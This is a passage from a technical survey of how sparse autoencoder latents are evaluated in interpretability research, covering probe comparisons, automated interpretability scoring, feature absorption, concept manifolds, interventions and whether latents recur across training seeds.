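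If researchers use the same data to choose the best of thousands of latents and to score it, the score will usually be too high. Suppose someone labels 20 texts, half of which contain a concept, and searches 16,384 latents that are unrelated to the concept. If each latent fires on each text with probability 1/2, it has about a 0.02% chance of being right on at least 18 texts. About three latents would therefore reach at least 90% accuracy by luck, but their accuracy on new texts would be about 50%. So researchers should choose the latent and its threshold on one part of the labelled data and score it on another. They should also use only the first part to choose among layers or dictionaries.

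### Latents against plain probes

A latent that matches a concept well should be useful for detecting it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They then trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared the probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

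For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to overfit. But SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the training set had as few as two examples, one class was rare, or up to half of the labels were flipped.

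SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent recognised mentions of living rooms with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Someone testing only in English could not tell whether the latent responds to living rooms or to the English words "living room".

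Earlier work found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also applied the ordinary methods to the whole text, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which apparent gains disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

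Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a similar result on a safety task, in which they trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. Their hardest test used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

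A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on this test. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents fitted it and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Some interpretability researchers replied that the experiment did not test how well SAEs decompose activations. They argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. They thought a fairer test would let people read the latents' descriptions and remove those that reflect accidental features of the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to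 rank the latents by relevance. This raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.02 and 0.05 on two datasets, much less than it had dropped. The DeepMind team answered that they would have accepted a small gap, but that such a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

The objection is reasonable for probes that use only a few latents, but it does not explain why a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction probe had no limit on the number of latents, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information.

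SAEs were more helpful for finding faults in datasets. One latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements, but its output often conflicted with the labels. By a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong, and on those sentences the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A latent can therefore score poorly because the labels are wrong. Ordinary probes also revealed both problems, but the team first noticed them through the latents.

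### From a latent to a concept

The oldest test of whether a direction means something to people is word intrusion, an odd-one-out task that dates from 2009. A person sees several words that score highly on one dimension and one word that does not, and has to find the intruder, such as "elephant" in "one, two, three, elephant". Klindt and colleagues report that people were right 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors. With sparse versions, they were right 71% of the time and agreed with one another more often. In a 2012 experiment with non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), a form of sparse coding, precision on such a task was 92%, compared with 46% for a dense method. The two experiments used different word vectors and baselines, so the larger gain does not show that NNSE is the better method.

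Which word is the intruder may depend on the context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems. People usually work out the context from the other words, so a longer list makes the task less ambiguous.

Language models replace human readers when there are thousands of latents to interpret, as in the automated interpretability scores above. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), this approach began in 2023, when GPT-4 described neurons based on texts that strongly activated them, and others soon applied similar techniques to SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses a typical setup, in which Llama 3.1 70B describes each latent based on 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted. The passages come in equal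 numbers from ten levels of activation strength, because the strongest examples alone can make a latent look more specific than it is.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe three ways to test a description on other passages and add a test that needs no description:

| Test | What the judge sees | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
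| Simulation | description and passage | how strongly the latent fires on a given token |
| Detection | description and passage | whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage |
| Fuzzing | description and passage with a highlighted token | whether the latent fires on that token |
| Intruder detection | five passages, no description | which passage does not activate the latent |

The detection score depends heavily on which non-activating passages the test includes. Suppose a latent fires only on French legal texts, and its description is "French text". With 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, of which 1% are French, a judge who follows the description would be right about 99.5% of the time. If the 50 non-activating passages were French news articles, accuracy would drop to 50%. Unless some of the non-activating passages are close to the concept, a high score doesn't show that the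 description is precise.

Some automatic descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Labelled data is good for catching such errors. A poor score may also mean only that the explaining model described a clear latent badly.

This is why Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, removed the description from the test. In intruder detection, a rater sees five passages, four that activate the latent at similar strength and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose tried this themselves on 56 latents from a small language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the four passages were among those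 that activated the latent most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so the test needs a capable judge. The scores for individual latents are less certain than the averages because each person saw only about 10 to 20 prompts per latent. With 10 prompts, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

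Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the latent and had it pick out the one with a different activation strength. This should be impossible if the latent stands for a simple yes-or-no feature. The model found a weak activation among strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong one among weak ones only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weak activations therefore often lack what the strong ones have in common, and the threshold for counting a latent as on can change which concept it seems to match.

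Another problem is that a dictionary's average score usually gives every latent the same weight. Suppose 90 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while 10 score 0.5 and each fires on 10%. The plain average is 0.86. Weighted by how often the latents fire, the average is 0.53, which is closer to what someone sees when looking up the active latents for a sentence. Smith and colleagues recommend considering such a weighted score because the plain average barely reflects frequent latents that are hard to interpret.

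### Feature splitting and absorption

The passages that activate a latent cannot show where it fails to fire. To find these failures, researchers need a concept they can check for on every token, and the first letter of a word is a convenient choice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activations for each word. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

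Some letters were spread over several latents. In one SAE, one latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it typically increases with dictionary size. For example, a larger dictionary may replace a single latent for mathematics with separate ones for algebra and geometry. If 70 of 100 tokens starting with L are lowercase, and each latent fires on every token of its own case and no others, the lowercase latent alone has a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82, while the two together reach 1. Researchers count a split when adding a latent to the classifier raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold that *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses.

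Splitting does little harm if each part is easy to describe. Absorption is harder to notice. One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount of the first-letter direction.

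The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" then has the activation vector p + c, and two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

- With separate columns p and c, both latents fire with strength 1. The sum of strengths is 2.
- With columns p and (p + c)/√2, only the second latent fires, with strength √2. The sum of strengths is about 1.41.

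For other words with S, both dictionaries use the first latent with strength 1, so the second dictionary has the lower loss overall. Counting active latents instead of adding up strengths increases its advantage, because it needs one latent for "short" instead of two. A one-pass encoder can also produce these codes. With encoder weights p − c, the first latent outputs 1 for p and 0 for p + c.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The SAE still recovered the other two features correctly. The data contained only sparse features that added up linearly, so the failure comes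 from the SAE's training objective.

Absorption lowers a latent's recall. Suppose 100 tokens start with S, and the main latent fires on 85 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.85 and its F1 is 0.92. Someone who looked only at the tokens it fires on would think the latent was perfect, because they all start with S. To find out whether absorption caused the 15 misses, researchers check whether the probe still detects the letter on those tokens, and whether another active latent contains the probe's direction. If the probe misses these tokens too, the model may not represent their first letter at that layer.

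Absorption is not the only cause of low recall, because precision and recall also vary with L0. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. No SAE matched the probe at any setting, and all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested showed some absorption. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, as the earlier figures for Gemma-2-2B showed. Until SAEs reliably avoid it, a latent that seems to track deception or bias may not activate in cases that have a more specific latent.

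### Concepts that are not one direction

For some concepts, no single latent can be a good match, even if the SAE represents the concept perfectly. For example, an SAE can represent the circle formed by the days of the week by giving each day its own latent. For the concept "day of the week", the Tuesday latent then has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/7, so its F1 is only 0.25, assuming all days are equally common. Alternatively, a few latents can fire on every day and encode the day in their relative strengths. For the concept "Tuesday", each of these latents has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/7, so its F1 is also 0.25.

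Manifolds are smooth shapes such as circles and curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for ages, temperatures, years and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs and checked how many latents it takes to reconstruct each shape. An ideal SAE would use a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the shape, but these SAEs spread each shape over many more latents than it has dimensions. In the manifold for years, for example, some latents fired on years that share a last digit, and others marked the decade.

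Tests on artificial shapes suggest that sparsity affects how well SAEs capture a shape. The SAEs did best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they split each shape among unrelated latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired at each point.

The latents of one shape can be grouped by when they fire. Bhalla and colleagues modelled the probability of each on-off pattern s, where sᵢ is 1 if latent i is on and −1 if it is off, as proportional to

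exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as the latents for Tuesday and Friday would. Strong values of either sign suggest that the latents belong to the same shape. Grouping by Jᵢⱼ correctly grouped nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, whereas grouping by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions did not. The test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping an unreliable workaround, but the result shows that latents of one concept don't have to point in similar directions.

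Image models have a related spatial problem. They divide a picture into small square patches and compute an activation vector for each. An ordinary SAE encodes every patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, the latent for a sofa may therefore miss patches in the middle of the sofa, where other latents fire instead. These missed patches again lower recall in the concept-match measures.

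The proposed remedy splits each patch's code into a part that should vary smoothly between neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. The experimenters tested it on DINOv2, an image model, with photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled every region. For each kind of object, they divided the best latent's F1 score by a linear probe's. For TopK SAEs, this ratio was 57.5% with the ordinary design and 65.4% with the new one.

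Even with the new design, the best latents had only about two-thirds of the probe's F1. The new SAE improved on the ordinary one but explained less of the variance, by 0.11 for broad regions and 0.37 for the finest detail. That loss may be acceptable for walls and sofas but less so for small objects.

### Changing the latent

Because a latent can match a concept without affecting what the network does, researchers also change it and see whether the matching behaviour changes. The simplest intervention, ablation, subtracts one latent's contribution from the activation vector:

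x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Everything else stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers then run the remaining layers and measure the behaviour that the concept should affect.

Chanin and colleagues measured how well a model identifies a word's first letter by taking its score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. For the word "short", ablating the latent for "short" reduced this difference far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore using first-letter information in a latent whose activations suggest only the word "short". A description based on those activations would miss this role. The main "starts with S" latent was not active on this word, so it could not affect the result.

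Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations. For a curved concept, this can move the activation vector to a place it doesn't normally occupy. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Wednesday to Thursday would be 0.90 from the centre, still close to the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually between neighbouring values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They think steering with single latents is often unreliable because it pushes activations off such shapes. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a latent is unrelated to the concept.

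An intervention also has to leave other behaviour alone, which is what RAVEL measures for facts about cities. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared latents with ordinary neurons in both respects, using Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. They first measured how differently a unit activates for different concepts. Their score builds on the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions of activation strengths, P and Q:

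JS(P, Q) = √( ½KL(P, M) + ½KL(Q, M) ), where M is the average of P and Q.

With base-2 logarithms, the measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. By this measure, SAE latents separated concepts better than neurons did.

They then tried to remove a concept from the model's behaviour by switching units off completely or only weakening them. Weakening latents gave more precise control than weakening neurons. The most careful method adjusts how much it weakens a unit according to how likely the concept is, given the unit's current activation. It removed concepts effectively with the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the experimenter changes a latent, even when the latent matches the concept well.

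## Testing whether the same features return after retraining

An intervention shows what a latent does in one dictionary. It does not show whether another dictionary, trained on the same activations, would contain that latent at all. If a latent for deception disappears when someone retrains the SAE from different starting weights, it may owe as much to those weights as to the network. Researchers test for this as follows:

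1. Train two SAEs, A and B, on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every latent of A and every latent of B. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, this gives about a billion cosines.
3. Match the latents of A with latents of B.
4. Choose a threshold, and count a latent as shared if its cosine with its match exceeds it.
5. Report the shared fraction, which is the number of shared latents divided by the size of the dictionary.

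The matching step is necessary because each dictionary lists its latents in an arbitrary order.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Suppose that A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest cosine in each row. The average of these values is the mean maximum cosine, here (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.87. But A1 and A2 both match B1, which leaves B2 unmatched. The result also depends on the direction of matching. Matching from B to A uses the largest value in each column, and these values (0.95, 0.80 and 0.75) average 0.83. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore averages the two directions.

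In one-to-one matching, each latent can have only one match. The Hungarian algorithm, which is also used to compute the MCC, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.82. It doesn't match A1 with B1, the most similar pair, because A2 would then have to be matched with B2 at 0.30 and the average would fall to 0.67.

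At a threshold of 0.85, nearest-neighbour matching finds two shared latents and one-to-one matching finds one. At 0.7, both find three. One-to-one matching is stricter because each latent needs its own counterpart, while nearest-neighbour matching lets several latents share one. In large dictionaries the choice usually matters little, since most latents are paired with their nearest neighbour under one-to-one matching too. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation.

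### Encoder, decoder and threshold

Two latents can have nearly the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs, so comparing decoders alone can count them as the same. A stricter rule matches encoders and decoders separately and requires both matchings to give each latent the same partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if both runs approach the same set of clearly separated features, the probability that the two matchings agree tends to 1.

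The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. At that threshold, two directions are about 46 degrees apart, and only 0.7² = 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The threshold is still far above chance in a wide layer. With 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16. Chance values are higher in narrow layers. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every stability score with the same score for random dictionaries. In its experiments with short training, the reconstruction error sometimes seemed to have converged when the decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random value.

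Dead latents lower the shared fraction because they tend to stay close to their random starting directions, so they rarely have a counterpart. If a dictionary of 1,000 latents has 200 dead ones and 480 shared ones, the shared fraction is 48% of all latents but 60% of the live ones. Some researchers take the absolute value of the cosine, so that opposite directions count as a match. This makes little sense for SAEs with non-negative strengths, because one latent can only add the direction that the other can only subtract.

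### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

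The cosines on Pythia fell into two groups. Some latents had a close counterpart, while the others, called orphans, were matched to a largely unrelated partner. The average cosine was 0.72 when the two matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. Replacing one-to-one matching with nearest neighbours hardly changed the fraction of shared latents.

They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, independently of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no counterpart. Some latents are therefore very likely to return and others very unlikely. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.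 Nine runs are too few to say where it would level off.

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings:

- Larger dictionaries had a smaller shared fraction.
- Allowing more active latents also reduced it.
- Longer training increased it.
- ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.
- The middle layers of the model gave similar results, while the early layers and the last one had less overlap.

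Orphans were often interpretable. On the detection test, with 200 passages per latent, automatic descriptions of the latents in two SAEs scored an average of 0.72. Latents that returned in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it, fired on fragments of words, and its description scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical. It does show that a single training run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful.

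### Why earlier studies found more agreement

Earlier studies of GPT-2, including Braun and colleagues' work on training against the model's output, found that different seeds shared more than 90% of latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute this higher overlap to the earlier studies' smaller dictionaries and their use of ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. For Braun and colleagues' result, the activation function is a more convincing explanation than dictionary size, because their dictionaries had 46,080 latents, more than the Pythia SAEs that shared only 42%. They also used the mean maximum cosine, which is never lower than the one-to-one average, but this makes little difference in practice.

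Agreement can also be high because two SAEs started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection, and the shared seed may explain some of their success. Checking that the seeds differ would rule out this explanation when comparing published SAEs.

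### Measuring stability for each latent

A shared fraction from two runs does not show which latents can be relied on. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the reference and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its latents:

reappearance rate = (other runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / (all other runs)

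A latent with a counterpart in 57 of the other 95 runs has a rate of 0.6. A latent counts as stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average rate was about 0.75. Most latents returned in a large share of runs or nearly all of them, while a smaller, separate group hardly ever returned. The average is higher than the 42% on Pythia, but the matching rule is easier to satisfy because it leaves out the encoder, and the model, training site and dictionary size also differ.

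The design of the SAE made a large difference:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of K. The most stable design, ReLU with L1, reconstructed the activations worst, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer it. In a separate comparison, 45% of the latents from the same TopK setting were stable and 8% were unstable, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points mean little.

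Increasing the number of active latents (K) reduced stability, as it had in the Pythia experiments. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised K from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share more than doubled. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much sharper drop after training on a billion tokens. About 64% of latents were stable at K = 64, 56% at K = 128 and almost none at K = 256.

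The effect of dictionary size was less consistent. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but increased it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the share rose only from 0.5% to 2%. So the finding that larger dictionaries are less reproducible does not hold for every model and layer.

In the standard GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising slowly at that point.

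### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To see how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of latents and measured reconstruction quality and the model's next-token loss. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Switching off the stable latents still worsened both measures much more.

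The automatic descriptions of unstable and stable latents also differed. Among latents whose descriptions scored well, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable ones and 32% of the stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 identified a latent's group correctly 88% of the time.

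Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the measures in Heap and colleagues' study largely did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable over a wide range of thresholds, but many of the latents' descriptions scored well.

### Subspaces that return when latents do not

Two dictionaries can cover the same part of activation space without having any latents in common. Suppose run A has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and run B has these three:

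- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The directions in B have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they span the same space as those in A. But no direction in A has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in B, so the shared fraction at a threshold of 0.7 is zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in GPT-2. They collected the decoder directions of one run's unstable latents in a matrix and used its singular value decomposition to find the r dimensions that capture most of their squared length. They then measured how much of the unstable directions X from another run lies in those dimensions:

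share captured = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here P projects onto the r dimensions from the original run, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the three-dimensional example with r = 3, the share is 1. On GPT-2, the dimensions from one run captured the unstable directions of another nearly as well as they captured those of their own run. A linear classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well on other runs.

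These subspaces are large. The unstable directions had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill evenly) of 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions also captures 59% of a typical direction's squared length. The classifier's transfer is therefore important evidence, because it shows that unstable latents occupy a recognisable region and do not just fill most of the space.

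An experiment with artificial data confirmed that this pattern can arise. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the plane itself reappeared more reliably than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

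### Carrying an ablation to another dictionary

Matching directions does not establish that two latents have the same effect on the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test ablates a latent at one layer and records how the network's final output changes. It then does the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed and compares the changes:

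output error = Σ‖Δ_match − Δ_latent‖² / Σ‖Δ_latent‖²

The sums run over several hundred images not used in training, and Δ is the change in the output. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if the match changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A pair is a strong match if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7.

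| Setting | L0 | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 79% | 70% |

No weak match passed the test in these settings. When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, and neither did any pair in which the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a match is real. But many strong matches failed, including 208 of 512 (41%) at layer 6 of DINOv2. Judging those 208 matches by their cosines would have given the wrong answer about their effect.

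The reason becomes clear from a similar error measured at the edited layer itself, which compares what the two latents add there. It equals

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' strengths across all image patches, and r is the overall strength of the match divided by that of the original latent. If c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, which is already too high. For given values of c and ρ, the error is lowest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². It can therefore be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot reach this even if they fire on exactly the same patches.

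This layer error mispredicted the result of the full test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines, with thresholds fitted on separate data, was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it was still more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of latents. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the full test, so it is practical for screening many matches.

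A latent might fail the test because the other dictionary splits it into several narrower ones. To allow for this, Li fitted a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE to the original latent's contribution. The combination passed for only slightly more pairs than the single match, and for at most 11 of the weak matches in any setting, so splitting explains few of the failures. The result also limits what one can conclude from recurring subspaces. Even if two dictionaries span the same space, their latents may fire on such different inputs that no fixed combination from one reproduces a latent from the other. However, the experiments cover only image networks, while the subspace results come from GPT-2.

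### A stable effect without stable latents

Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied small networks that learn to solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. For each network, they trained three SAEs with 512 latents each on a layer of 128 neurons. Hardly any latents returned from one SAE to another. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was 0.35, and only 1–2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. For comparison, among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.27 with it.

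Some latents still corresponded closely to physical quantities, with correlations of up to 0.95. Removing a latent changed the solution mainly in a limited part of the space-time domain. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within 17% of the domain on average, compared with 70% of the domain for principal components. Patil and colleagues report that this localisation was stable even though the latents were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

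Their evidence for this conclusion is weak. The conclusion is about retrained physics networks, but the low cosines come from retrained SAEs, and they measure the effects with only one of the three SAEs per network. They state that the localisation score had a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their table gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads may include differences between concepts as well as between networks.

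Stable localisation also has a simpler explanation. The output of these networks is a linear function of the edited layer, so removing latent k changes the output at each point by the latent's strength there, zₖ, times a constant. The output therefore changes only where the latent fires. Any SAE with similarly sparse latents would produce similarly localised effects, whether or not it had found the same features.

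The SAEs may also not have trained long enough to converge. Each received only about 1,200 updates (600 passes through 16,000 training points in batches of 8,192), while Li used 20,000. Between 77 and 141 latents were active on average, which is a lot for a layer with 128 neurons. The case shows that SAEs can have latents that match known concepts even when their dictionaries agree little more than random ones, but it does not establish that the same effects return from one SAE to the next.

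### What a low shared fraction proves

If the shared fraction is low, the two dictionaries cannot both be complete and correct lists of the network's features. Suppose a layer has exactly 100 features and each dictionary has 100 latents. If 80 latents in each are correct, the dictionaries must share at least 60 correct latents. By the same reasoning, a shared fraction of 42% means that at most 71% of the latents across the two dictionaries can be correct.

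This limit disappears if the layer has more features than the dictionary has latents. If the layer has 1,000 features, two dictionaries of 100 latents could both be correct and have no features in common. In a language model, an orphan may therefore be a real feature that the other run had too few latents to include. The interpretable orphans on Pythia are consistent with this.

A low fraction of stable latents also doesn't prove that the network has no definite set of features. Several kinds of SAE missed almost all of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so the training method can fail even when there is a single right answer. The drop from 64% stable latents to almost none when K rises from 64 to 256 also suggests that a low fraction can come from the method, since changing K alters the SAE but not the network. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully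 divides up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. Their results support this for individual SAEs, but don't settle whether a better method would find a complete list.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can all make the same mistake, so high agreement does not show that their features are correct. In the earlier example of absorption, the dictionary that merged "starts with S" into the latent for "short" had a lower loss than the correct one. Training from different seeds would therefore tend to produce the merged version each time, and the shared fraction would be high.

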